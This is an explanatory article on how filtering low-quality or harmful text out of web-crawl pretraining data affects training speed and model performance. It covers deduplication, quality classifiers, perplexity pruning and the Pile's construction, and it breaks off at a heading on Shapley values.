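# Filtering Pretraining Data: How Removing Low-Quality or Harmful Text Affects Training Speed and Model Performance

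## Pretraining corpora and how training speed is measured

Filtering pretraining data means scoring the documents in a large text collection and discarding some of them before a language model trains on the rest. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building the model, in which it learns to predict what comes next at each position in the text. Most of the text comes from the open web, much of it is junk, and training time is expensive, so nearly all developers filter. Some also filter to keep toxic or dangerous text away from the model. Even an already cleaned collection can contain text that slows training. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) removed such text from part of the Pile, a curated public dataset, and a small model trained on the remainder needed about a quarter fewer steps to perform as well as one trained on the unfiltered text.

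### Loss and the training step

A model takes in text as tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) notes that tokens can also be bytes or single characters. Each web page, article or book is a document, and the whole collection is the corpus. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that processed 5.5 trillion tokens in pretraining. The two later stages of its base training used only about 100 billion tokens each.

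At every position the model gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | the tokens before it), summed over T tokens

A lower loss is better. A token that the model had given a probability of 1/4 adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to the sum. A model that gives every possible token the same probability has a loss of about 10.8 with the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) used in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026). A loss of 3.75 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 43. Loss depends on the tokenizer and the text, so a loss of 3.75 in one paper cannot be compared with a loss of 3.43 in another.

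To compare two training sets, researchers train a model on each and compute both models' loss on the same validation set, which is text kept out of training. Loss on the training text would be misleading because it also depends on how predictable that text is. A corpus of only cookie notices, for example, would give a very low loss.

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The model processes a small batch of text, and the training program works out the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues write one such step as

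w(t+1) = w(t) − η(t) × Σ ∇ℓ(w(t), z), summed over the documents z in the batch

Here w(t) stands for all the parameters at step t, ℓ for the loss on one document, ∇ℓ for its gradient, and η(t) for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. (In practice one averages over the batch; they fold that into the learning rate.)

Suppose a model has a single parameter, currently 2.0, and a learning rate of 0.1. A batch holds two documents, with gradients of 3 and −1. The gradients sum to 2, so the parameter moves to 1.8. Without the second document, it would have moved to 1.7. If lowering the parameter reduces validation loss, the second document has cut the model's progress by a third. This is the basic sense in which a document can slow training. Even a high-quality document can do this, since whether it slows training depends only on the direction of its gradient.

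One full pass over a training set is an epoch. The standard training run in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had 250,000 steps, each using 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. That makes 131 billion tokens, or nearly six epochs of their dataset of roughly 22 billion. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. The validation loss fell at first, then rose because the model had started to overfit, meaning that it fit the peculiarities of its training text. Overfitting matters for filtering because a strict filter leaves less text, so repetition starts sooner.

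### From web crawl to training set

Pretraining corpora usually start from the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has downloaded web pages in bulk since 2007 and shares them for free. Its *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data* reports a total of over 300 billion pages. Its *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.16 billion pages, or 371 tebibytes before compression, from a single crawl over two weeks of that month.

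A stored web page consists largely of the code that lays it out, so the text has to be extracted. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) lists the compressed size of that crawl's raw pages as 84.78 tebibytes and that of the extracted text as 5.84 tebibytes, about a fourteenth as much.

How text is extracted from web pages affects model performance. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) compares four sources of text, all passed through the same URL and language filters. Models trained on Common Crawl's ready-made text files averaged 40.57% on a set of benchmarks, while those trained on text from three dedicated extraction programs averaged 44.02% to 44.74%, depending on the program. A dataset can therefore look low-quality partly because of the software used to extract its text.

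*FineWeb2* (2025) describes a typical process. It took the raw files from almost 100 crawls, dropped addresses on a blocklist of adult sites, extracted the text, and used a program to identify each document's language. The program classified about 40% of the documents as English.

The remaining text forms a pool from which developers select a training set. Albalak and colleagues divide any selection method into a utility function, which gives each piece of text a number, and a selection mechanism, which turns that number into a decision. For example, the utility might be the estimated likelihood that a page comes from Wikipedia, and the mechanism might keep every page that scores above 0.9. Selection can remove most of the pool. DCLM-Pool, which Mohri and colleagues use, holds 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text from before 2023. DCLM-Baseline, a widely used dataset filtered from that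 pool, has about 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2% of the original.

### Three ways to measure convergence speed

Convergence speed is how much training a model needs to reach a given result. Researchers define that result in three common ways, and the choice can change how the same two datasets rank.

The simplest way to measure training speed is to fix a target loss and count the steps needed to reach it. Wang and colleagues did this with a target of 3.75. The comparison takes two training runs and no extra theory, but the result depends on the target. The following invented numbers describe one model trained separately on an unfiltered corpus and on a filtered subset of it.

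| Target loss | Steps, unfiltered | Steps, filtered | Speed-up from filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 2.0 |
| 3.6 | 50,000 | 30,000 | 1.67 |
| 3.4 | 100,000 | 80,000 | 1.25 |
| 3.3 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 1.0 |
| 3.2 | 300,000 | never | none |

The measured speedup from filtering depends on the loss at which training runs are compared. In this example, filtering doubles training speed to a loss of 4.0 but increases it by only a quarter to a loss of 3.4. The loss curves cross at 160,000 steps, after which the model trained on the unfiltered corpus has the lower loss. The model trained on the filtered corpus never reaches 3.2, perhaps because it has by then trained on every document many times. Mohri and colleagues found crossings of this kind in real training runs.

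Small differences in loss matter because loss curves flatten as training goes on. In the table, the two runs are only about 0.1 apart after 50,000 steps, but the unfiltered run needs about 20,000 more steps to close that gap.

Steps are a poor unit once the models or the batches differ in size. The alternative is to count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the single additions and multiplications that training consists of. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, there is a handy estimate:

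FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Kaplan and colleagues explain where the 6 comes from. To make a prediction, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter per token. Computing the gradient takes about twice as many operations, which adds the other four.

Ettinger and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens, which took an estimated 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹²), or about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. The run lasted 9.5 days on 512 chips and another 35 days on 1,024, including interruptions, so each chip averaged roughly 300 trillion operations per second. Chinchilla, the model in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), had more than twice as many parameters (70 billion) but trained on only 1.4 trillion tokens, so by the same formula it took a little over half the compute.

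The estimate is rough for small models because it depends on whether the parameters of the embedding, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, are counted. Kaplan and colleagues left them out, while the Chinchilla work included them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference. In a model with 12 layers and a width of 768, the embedding of a 50,000-word vocabulary holds nearly a third of all parameters, but in a very large model its share is too small to matter much. Filtering experiments mostly use small models, so readers may want to check which count a paper uses.

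When researchers measure training speed in compute, they usually set a target score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, and report a compute multiplier. This is the compute needed to reach a given result with one dataset, divided by the compute needed with a better dataset. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) explains that a multiplier of 2 means equal performance at half the training compute. If model and batch size stay fixed, compute is proportional to the number of training steps, so 25% fewer steps gives a multiplier of 1/0.75, or about 1.33.

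A compute multiplier depends on the baseline used. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a multiplier of 2.1 for its selection method against DCLM-Baseline and 4.7 against unfiltered data. These figures come from curves fitted to results from more than 500 models, so they are much more reliable than a comparison of two runs. They still assume that each model divides its compute budget well between parameters and tokens. The multiplier also counts only training compute, so if scoring the documents takes a lot of compute, that has to be added separately.

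A third approach ignores cost and looks for the best result that a dataset can give. Mohri and colleagues define it as

L*(D) = the minimum, over all model sizes M and step counts N, of the loss after training on dataset D

As the target gets harder, a speed comparison becomes a comparison of L*, so I include this minimum here even though it is not strictly a speed. In the invented table, the filtered corpus reaches 3.6 faster but has a higher L*. Nobody can compute L* exactly, so Mohri and colleagues approximate it by increasing M and N over several orders of magnitude until the improvement levels off or they run out of compute.

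Kim and colleagues estimate a similar limit from a formula. For 200 million training tokens, and with training settings tuned to prevent overfitting, their losses fit 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43, where N is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives a loss of 3.60 for 300 million parameters and 3.47 for 1.4 billion, and approaches 3.43 as models grow. Four model sizes are few for fitting a curve, though repeats with different random seeds moved the limit by at most 0.02.

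The more useful measure depends on whether compute or text is scarce. When there is more text than the available compute can process, the natural choice is the compute needed to reach a target. But Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by a factor of 1.03 a year while spending on pretraining compute grows by a factor of 4. If that continues, the best reachable result will become more relevant.

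### What "bad data" can mean

People use "bad data" for several different things, and there is no reason to expect the same filter to deal with all of them.

Some text carries no information. Mohri and colleagues created an extreme example by making up 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and stringing them together at random. A model can learn to recognise this gibberish and even learn its vocabulary, but that doesn't help it with English. Training on such text wastes steps and whatever capacity goes into predicting it.

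A duplicated document may be excellent, but training on its hundredth copy uses compute that could have gone to new text. Duplication also differs from running several epochs, because it mostly repeats the documents that were copied most on the web, while an epoch repeats everything equally.

Some text is irrelevant to the chosen test. A good poem does little for a model tested only on mathematics, and its gradient may well push the model in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the Pile documents with negative scores may simply come from fields far from their validation text, although they also found plain junk among them. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) goes further and makes quality depend on the training run. It defines a document as high quality for a particular run if using some of the training budget on it improves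 performance on the target from the model's current state.

False text poses another problem because it looks just like true text. A large enough model can separate gibberish from ordinary prose because the two look different. But if a corpus named Copenhagen as the capital of France enough times, Mohri and colleagues expect that the model would learn the wrong capital. They also used a language model to check how common such text is. In four subjects from a standard multiple-choice exam, web documents that supported the right answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least ten to one. The check was brief, and most of the documents neither supported nor contradicted the answer.

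Dangerous text may be entirely accurate, though it is often grouped with false text. Correct instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous because they are correct, and a model could learn a fair amount of ordinary chemistry from them.

"Harmful to learning" and "harmful in content" are separate properties of a document. A document is harmful to learning if training on it raises the validation loss or delays reaching a target. This can be measured, though the result can change with the validation set, the model and the stage of training. Whether a document is harmful in content depends on its meaning and on what people might do with it, which validation loss doesn't measure. Random strings are harmful to learning but have no harmful content. A fluent racist essay has harmful content but may help learning, because it is grammatical English and could easily lower the loss on text from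 internet forums.

Quality filters and harm filters are easy to confuse because in practice they sit in the same pipeline. *FineWeb2*, for example, applies a blocklist of adult sites, which is a rule about content, and then a language threshold that is unrelated to harm. Xu and colleagues also treat classifiers that flag text as undesirable regardless of its quality, such as those for toxic language or private information, as a separate group. A faster fall in loss after filtering and a drop in the slurs a model produces are separate results, and neither is evidence of the other.

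## How rules, deduplication and quality classifiers filter a web crawl

Most public pipelines for cleaning web text work in roughly the same order. Given a blog post about mending a bicycle puncture, for example, a pipeline would check the page's address, extract the post from the surrounding menu, cookie notice and like counter, identify its language, apply rules about its form, and look for copies on other sites. Many pipelines then score the remaining documents with a quality classifier, a small model that compares each document with examples chosen as good.

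*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic et al., 2023) describes such a pipeline, without the classifier, and reports how many documents were left after each stage. Of the crawled documents, 48% remained after language identification, 23% after the rules, and a little over 10% after deduplication.

### Address, text and language

Filtering starts with each page's web address because checking it takes almost no computation. For RefinedWeb, Penedo and colleagues blocked 4.6 million domains, mostly fraudulent or adult, and also scored the words in each address. They found that common blocklists include popular blogging platforms, so the puncture post could be removed here just because of where its author published it. They also blocked Wikipedia because they expected developers to add it separately.

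Rules that block single words also remove pages they shouldn't. C4, a widely used dataset made by cleaning one 2019 web crawl, leaves out any page containing a word from a list of "bad words". Penedo and colleagues warn that such rules easily remove medical and legal pages. In *When Less is More*, Marion, Üstün and colleagues (2023) cite Dodge and colleagues' finding that word blocklists disproportionately remove text by and about minorities.

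Next, an extraction program tries to separate the post from the menu and the cookie notice. Common Crawl's ready-made text files are a poor substitute, as the Blu-WERP comparison showed. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in *DataComp-LM*, a testbed that fixes the model and training settings and changes only the dataset. Its main score, Core, averages accuracy over 22 tasks, rescaled so that 0 means guessing and 100 means every answer is right. Models with 1.4 billion parameters scored 24.5 when trained on 28.8 billion tokens of text extracted with trafilatura, 24.1 with resiliparse and 20.7 with the ready-made files. Li and colleagues chose resiliparse because it runs eight times faster than trafilatura.

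Extraction leaves behind some text from the page's interface, such as "3 likes" or a button label. The RefinedWeb pipeline deletes these lines, and discards the whole document if they make up more than 5% of it. A short post surrounded by many buttons can easily exceed that limit.

The language filter is a fastText classifier, a small and very fast program that identifies a page's language from short runs of characters. The version in RefinedWeb was trained on Wikipedia to recognize 176 languages. The pipeline drops a page if its top language scores below 0.65, which usually means that the page has no natural text. A page that mixes two languages may also fall below this threshold, even if it is well written.

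### Rules for repetition and unnatural text

The next filters are rules of thumb about a document's form, many of which come from DeepMind's work on its Gopher model. The repetition rule discards a document if too large a share of its lines, paragraphs or short word sequences are duplicates. The stop-word rule requires at least two occurrences of words from a list of eight very common English words, such as "the", "of" and "with". It removes lists of keywords and product codes, but it would also remove a page containing only a table of boiling points. Other rules set limits on a document's length and its ratio of symbols to words.

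C4's blunter rules delete every line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark and every document that contains a curly bracket, which removes most program code. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tested these rules one at a time while building FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens from 96 crawls. For each version of the data, they trained two models of 1.71 billion parameters on about 28 billion tokens and averaged the two models' scores.

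The punctuation rule gave the largest gain of any single rule on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a passage, but it removed about 30% of all tokens. The other C4 rules together did better than the punctuation rule alone and removed only about 7%. Penedo and colleagues therefore adopted every C4 rule except the punctuation rule.

FineWeb also used a search, rather than intuition, to find filtering rules. It computed more than 50 statistics on a better and a worse version of the same old crawl and looked for values that were much more common in the worse one. This produced 16 candidate rules, three of which survived testing. They discard a document if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together, the three rules removed about 22% of tokens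 and raised the average benchmark score by about one percentage point. They also discard good text such as poems and song lyrics, which have short lines and little end-of-line punctuation.

Rules written for one dataset don't always improve another. When Penedo and colleagues applied the RefinedWeb rules to four existing datasets, models trained on three of them became more accurate. On the fourth, a version of the web dataset OSCAR, the rules removed 40% of the text and accuracy fell by 0.4 points.

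### Exact and near-duplicates

The puncture post is now clean English text, but copies of it remain on other sites. Exact deduplication looks for strings that match token by token. One method builds a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted by the text that follows it, which puts repeated passages next to each other. The RefinedWeb pipeline cuts out any repeated passage of more than 50 tokens. This can remove a licence notice and keep the article around it, but it leaves a gap in the text.

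Copies with small changes need a measure of similarity. MinHash, the usual method, treats a document as the set of all sequences of, say, five consecutive words in it. The similarity of documents A and B is the number of sequences they share divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two versions of the post contain 700 sequences each and share 600, the union has 800 and J is 0.75.

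Computing J for every pair of documents would take far too long, so MinHash estimates it from short summaries. A hash function assigns each word sequence an effectively random number, and the summary keeps only the document's smallest number. Every sequence in the two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. The two documents' minimums match if and only if they share that sequence, which has probability J. The fraction of matches across many hash functions is therefore a good estimate of J.

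Even comparing summaries pair by pair is too slow. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, estimated that it would have taken them several hundred thousand years. The solution is to group the hashes into buckets and compare only documents that agree on a whole bucket. FineWeb uses 112 hashes in 14 buckets of 8, so the probability that a pair counts as duplicates is

P = 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴

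That comes to about 5% for J = 0.5, 77% for J = 0.75 and more than 99.9% for J = 0.9. The pipeline then joins overlapping pairs into clusters and keeps one document from each at random. If A matches C and C matches B, A and B end up in the same cluster even if they are not very similar.

MinHash works poorly on short templates. A 20-word advertisement has 16 five-word sequences, and changing one word in the middle alters five of them. The two versions share 11 of 21 distinct sequences, so J is about 0.52, and FineWeb's settings detect such a pair only about 8% of the time.

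Deduplication can also remove too much. Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated all 96 crawls in FineWeb together, starting with the newest, which removed up to 90% of the oldest crawls. A model trained on the result was barely better than one trained without deduplication. They then trained two models on text from a 2013 crawl, one on the 31 billion tokens that deduplication had kept and the other on 171 billion tokens recovered from the text it had removed. The kept text was worse, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords, perhaps because good pages stay online and reappear in later crawls, while much of the junk appears only once.

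FineWeb settled on deduplicating each crawl separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and gave scores equal to RefinedWeb's. A post that stayed online for years can therefore appear in the dataset dozens of times. The paper hypothesizes that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that thinning out clusters of fewer than about a hundred does harm.

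### fastText classifiers and language-model ratings

After rules and deduplication the pool still holds a great deal of dull or useless prose, which is what quality classifiers are for. The fastText classifier in DCLM represents a document by its words and pairs of neighbouring words. Each has a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. The program averages these into one vector v for the document and computes

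score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·v + b))

where w and b are also learned. The score lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that the document belongs with the positive examples. Because the program sees nothing longer than a word pair, it cannot tell a correct explanation from a wrong one in the same style.

Li and colleagues trained their classifier on about 400,000 documents, half positive and half negative. The negatives were random pages from their own reproduction of RefinedWeb, so some of them were good pages. The positives came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and from high-scoring posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. They then kept the 10% of crawled documents that the classifier scored highest.

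To test these choices, they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens each. MMLU, the second score in the table, is an exam covering many subjects with four options per question, so guessing gives about 25%.

| Positive examples | Share of documents kept | Core | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and Reddit explanations | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| OpenHermes and Reddit explanations | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
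| OpenHermes and Reddit explanations | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |

The choice of positive examples mattered more than the threshold. Wikipedia examples gave a Core score more than five points lower than the best-performing examples did. The MMLU scores are all close to guessing, so they are much less informative. The best-performing examples were questions with answers, the same format as many benchmarks, and later work has questioned what such classifiers measure.

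To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had a large language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, rate 460,000 FineWeb pages for educational value from 0 to 5, adding points for each criterion a page met. The researchers prompted it to focus on primary and middle-school knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages. Rating all 15 trillion tokens with this model would have taken too much compute, so they trained a linear model to predict the ratings from each page's embedding, a vector that represents its content. Running the linear model on FineWeb still took 6,000 hours on H100 chips. They kept pages with a rounded score of at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens.

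On 50,000 pages held back for testing, the linear model reached an F1 score of 82% at that threshold. F1 combines the share of selected pages that were suitable with the share of suitable pages that the model selected. The test compared the model's selections with Llama's ratings, so the score measures agreement with Llama, not whether Llama's ratings were accurate.

A 1.71-billion-parameter model trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 33% for plain FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it scored 57%, compared with 46%. The model also learned faster on FineWeb-Edu, reaching 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens. Reaching that level with Matrix, the next best public dataset on that test, took 300 billion tokens.

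The filter tends to keep pages on education, history and politics and remove pages on business, entertainment and travel. The model trained on plain FineWeb was better at predicting Reddit, Twitter and general web text, while the FineWeb-Edu model was better on Wikipedia, academic papers and code. The threshold of 3 was a compromise between performance on knowledge tests and on benchmarks such as HellaSwag. The filter would probably keep the puncture post if it explained how a patch seals the hole, but might remove it if it mainly told the story of a ruined ride.

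Li and colleagues compared FineWeb-Edu with DCLM-Baseline, the dataset that their fastText filter produced, using models of about 7 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Training tokens | Core | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.14 trillion | 38.7 | 26.3 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.28 trillion | 41.9 | 37.3 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.14 trillion | 44.1 | 38.3 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.28 trillion | 48.9 | 50.8 |

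Training on DCLM-Baseline gave higher scores on both tests with half the tokens, which implies a compute multiplier above 2 at this scale. In a longer run, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline mixed with code and mathematics. It scored 63.7% on MMLU, close to the 66.2% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much compute. These were leading results for public data in 2024, but datasets from 2026 improve on them. DCLM-Baseline models were weaker at code and mathematics than at language tasks.

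### How much text each filter removes

Mohri and colleagues applied several of these filters to a random sample of about 670 million tokens from DCLM-Pool. They ran each of the first three filters in the table separately on the whole sample.

| Filter | Share of tokens left | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English filter alone | 28.2% | 189 million |
| Repetition filter alone | 45.3% | 304 million |
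| Stop-word filter alone | 50.4% | 338 million |
| RefinedWeb recipe | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline recipe | 2.1% | 14 million |

If the three filters removed text independently, applying them all would leave 0.282 × 0.453 × 0.504, or about 6.4%. The RefinedWeb recipe includes all three and other rules, yet it leaves 13%, so the filters must remove much of the same text. For example, a page in Portuguese fails the English filter and almost certainly the stop-word filter. It may also fail the repetition filter, since rules tuned on English can remove too much in other languages.

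Most of the text that the RefinedWeb recipe removes is in languages other than English, so it keeps 46% of the English text (13 / 28.2) even though it keeps only 13% overall. DCLM-Baseline keeps only 16% of the remaining tokens. Nearly all of that drop must come from the quality classifier, because a small random sample contains few copies for deduplication to remove.

A developer who wanted a trillion tokens of training text would need to start with about 3.5 trillion using only the English filter, 7.7 trillion using the RefinedWeb recipe and 48 trillion using the DCLM-Baseline recipe. DCLM-Baseline, the strictest of the three, suits a developer with plenty of text but limited compute. With enough compute, the unfiltered sample gave the lowest loss.

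### Perplexity pruning

A perplexity filter runs an existing model, the reference model, over each piece of text and selects text by how predictable it is. Perplexity, the exponential of the model's loss, is higher when text is less predictable. People who use these filters usually assume that unpredictable text is bad.

Marion and colleagues tested that assumption on 7.6 billion tokens from a May 2022 web crawl that other filters had already cleaned. They ranked the text by perplexity, kept the lowest, middle or highest part of the ranking, and trained new models with 124 million parameters. Each model trained on 33 billion tokens, so those with less text repeated it more often.

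Keeping the most predictable text gave the worst results. The best results came from keeping the middle of the ranking produced by a reference model with 52 billion parameters. Keeping the middle half lowered perplexity on held-out text by 0.97% compared with using all the text, and keeping the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. These gains are small, since a 0.97% drop in perplexity lowers loss by only about 0.01. The more useful finding may be that removing 70% of the text did not hurt performance. After further training, the models trained on the middle half did slightly better than the baseline on four of six language tasks and slightly worse on the other two. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, perplexity improved by up to 1.5%, but at that size even random pruning sometimes beat the full dataset.

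Low perplexity is a poor guide to quality because junk can be very predictable. In *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2026) found that perplexity filters kept questions without answers and documents that repeated common phrases. One filter gave a poor score to a detailed account of an art installation in Manchester, probably because its word combinations were unusual.

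### Removing near-duplicates by meaning

MinHash compares wording, so it misses pages with much the same content in different words. In *D4*, Tirumala, Simig and colleagues grouped web documents by their embeddings and found dense clusters that MinHash had left in place, including Nike advertisements generated from a single template.

Their method computes each document's embedding with a small language model of 125 million parameters, and then has three steps:

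1. Group the embeddings into clusters and remove documents that lie very close to another in the same cluster, keeping 75% of the total.
2. Cluster the remaining documents again, because the duplicates had distorted the first set of clusters.
3. Remove the documents nearest to the centre of each new cluster until the dataset reaches the desired size.

In the main experiment, D4 kept a quarter of the documents overall, so its last step removed two thirds of those left by the first. The documents removed in that step are typical of their topic, and D4 does not check whether they are bad. Among thousands of guides to mending punctures, for example, it tends to keep the unusual ones.

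Tirumala and colleagues trained two models with 6.7 billion parameters, one on 100 billion tokens selected this way and the other on 100 billion randomly chosen tokens. The model trained on selected data reached the other's perplexity in about 20% fewer steps, a compute multiplier of 1.25, and ended with 2% higher average accuracy on 16 tasks. The effect on perplexity depended on the validation text, however. As selection became stricter, perplexity on web text moved in the opposite direction from perplexity on other text, such as books and Wikipedia.

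They also tested whether well-chosen text is worth repeating. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens in three ways. The figures below are perplexities on text from outside the web crawls.

| Training text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 40 billion random tokens, once | 16.27 |
| 20 billion random tokens, twice | 16.39 |
| 20 billion tokens chosen by D4, twice | 16.10 |

Repeating random text hurt performance slightly, but repeating the text selected by D4 worked better than training on new random text. The differences are small but well outside the variation between repeated runs.

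### Ask-LLM and convergence speed

In a method called Ask-LLM, Sachdeva and colleagues prompt a language model to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a document contains informative signal for pretraining, and they use the probability of "yes" as the document's score. Under the prompt's criteria, a document should be well formatted, contain usable knowledge, and have no harmful, racist or sexist content. Because the score combines usefulness for learning with harmfulness, the results can't show whether selecting useful text or removing harmful text made the difference.

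Sachdeva and colleagues trained T5-Large, a model with 800 million parameters, on all or part of C4, which holds 184 billion tokens. Every model trained on 524 billion tokens, repeating text as needed. The model trained on the best 60% of C4 matched the final result of training on all of C4 well before the end of its run. They report a speed-up of 44% for perplexity on high-quality text, 50% for the language-understanding benchmark SuperGLUE and 70% for its predecessor, GLUE.

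The Ask-LLM compute calculation treats the 44% as a 44% cut in training, which is a speedup of about 1.8 times. It puts training on all of C4 at 24 accelerator-hours and scoring it with a medium-sized judge at 10. A shorter run with scoring therefore takes 0.56 × 24 + 10, or 23.44 hours. This saves almost nothing on a single run, so Ask-LLM is worthwhile only if a developer reuses the scores or trains a model much larger than the judge.

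Ask-LLM also worked with far less text. Trained on the 10% of C4 that Ask-LLM rated highest, T5-Large scored 44.2% on MMLU after instruction training, compared with 40.7% when trained on the full dataset. A random 10% gave 41.8%, so only part of the gain came from the selection. Smaller judge models tended to accept advertising copy that larger ones rejected. Different judge models often rated the same document differently, but the models trained on their selections performed about equally well.

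T5 is an encoder-decoder model, a design that most current language models don't use. Google did use a variant of Ask-LLM for its Gemma 3 models, but Li and colleagues found a smaller advantage for Ask-LLM when they compared several selectors on the same pool, using conventional models with 1.4 billion parameters.

| Selector | Core |
|---|---|
| Rules and deduplication only | 27.5 |
| Removal of near-duplicates by embedding | 27.1 |
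| Ask-LLM | 28.6 |
| Lowest perplexity | 29.0 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

The model-based method that needed the least compute performed best. Li and colleagues could not properly examine how much results varied between runs, so the gap between Ask-LLM and perplexity may be due to chance. The good result for low perplexity seems to contradict the findings of Marion and colleagues, but they measured how well a model predicted ordinary web text, whereas Li and colleagues used benchmarks. Li and colleagues' reference model had also learned from Wikipedia, books and research papers, so the pages it gave low perplexity probably resembled those sources. The embedding method in the table is only the first step of D4.

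### How the Pile was assembled

Gao and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI relied much more on choosing sources than on filtering documents when they built the Pile. They combined 22 collections into 825 gibibytes of mostly English text. They gave extra weight to sources they considered good, so one pass over the Pile includes Wikipedia three times and most academic sources twice. The table shows seven of the largest components.

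| Component | Share of the Pile | Selection and cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (Common Crawl pages) | 18.1% | English filter, fastText classifier, MinHash |
| PubMed Central (medical papers) | 14.4% | Conversion to plain text |
| Books3 | 12.1% | Almost none |
| OpenWebText2 | 10.0% | Links with a Reddit score of at least 3, MinHash |
| Scientific preprints | 9.0% | Conversion; failed conversions dropped |
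| GitHub (program code) | 7.6% | Projects with over 100 stars, files up to 100 kB |
| Stack Exchange | 5.1% | Top three answers with at least three upvotes |

"Well-curated" therefore means mainly that people chose the sources with care. Nobody checked most of the documents individually, and Gao and colleagues left quality filtering of the code to later work. They lacked the memory to compare the whole collection, so they deduplicated only within OpenWebText2 and Pile-CC, where they found duplicate rates of 28% and 26%.

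The Pile-CC filter also deliberately kept some low-scoring pages. Its fastText classifier used OpenWebText2 as the positive examples, and the filter kept 23.9% of pages, a share that Gao and colleagues chose to get the amount of text they needed. They used a random threshold from OpenAI's GPT-3 that keeps a page with score s with probability 1/(2 − s)³, so a page with a score of zero had a one-in-eight chance of being kept.

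To test the Pile, Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 40-gigabyte samples of the Pile, raw Common Crawl and CC-100, a web dataset filtered by perplexity. As expected, the model trained on the Pile was far better at predicting the Pile's own test set. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the Pile model scored 50.1%, about the same as the CC-100 model's 49.7%, while the raw Common Crawl model scored 43.8%. But the raw Common Crawl model was better than the CC-100 model at predicting the Pile's varied text. Gao and colleagues suspect that the perplexity filter removed too much of the web's diversity because it kept only text that resembled Wikipedia.

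Later experiments weakened the case for adding hand-picked sources. Li and colleagues replaced a third of several web datasets with Wikipedia, books, code and similar text. The change raised the Core score of models trained on C4 by 2.2 points but lowered it by 1.2 points for DCLM-Baseline, so good filtering of web pages can make such additions unnecessary or counterproductive.

Penedo and colleagues also ran the Pile through the RefinedWeb rules and deduplication, after loosening some rules that would have deleted books and code. This removed 66% of the text. A one-billion-parameter model trained on 27 billion tokens of the remainder averaged 55.2% on six tasks, up from 53.4% with the original Pile. Deduplication alone raised the score by 1.1 points and the rules alone by 0.8. The six tasks cover common sense, reading and school science, so they don't test whether the cleaned Pile would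 also improve performance on the kinds of programming and academic text that Gao and colleagues deliberately included.

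## How a training run assigns a value to each document

Rules, classifiers and language-model ratings depend only on a document's text, while data attribution estimates how much the document raised or lowered a model's performance. Wang and colleagues used an attribution method called In-Run Data Shapley to find the text that slowed training on the Pile. The method computes a score for every document while the model trains. The score is positive if the document lowered the loss on a validation set and negative if it raised the loss.

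### The Shapley value

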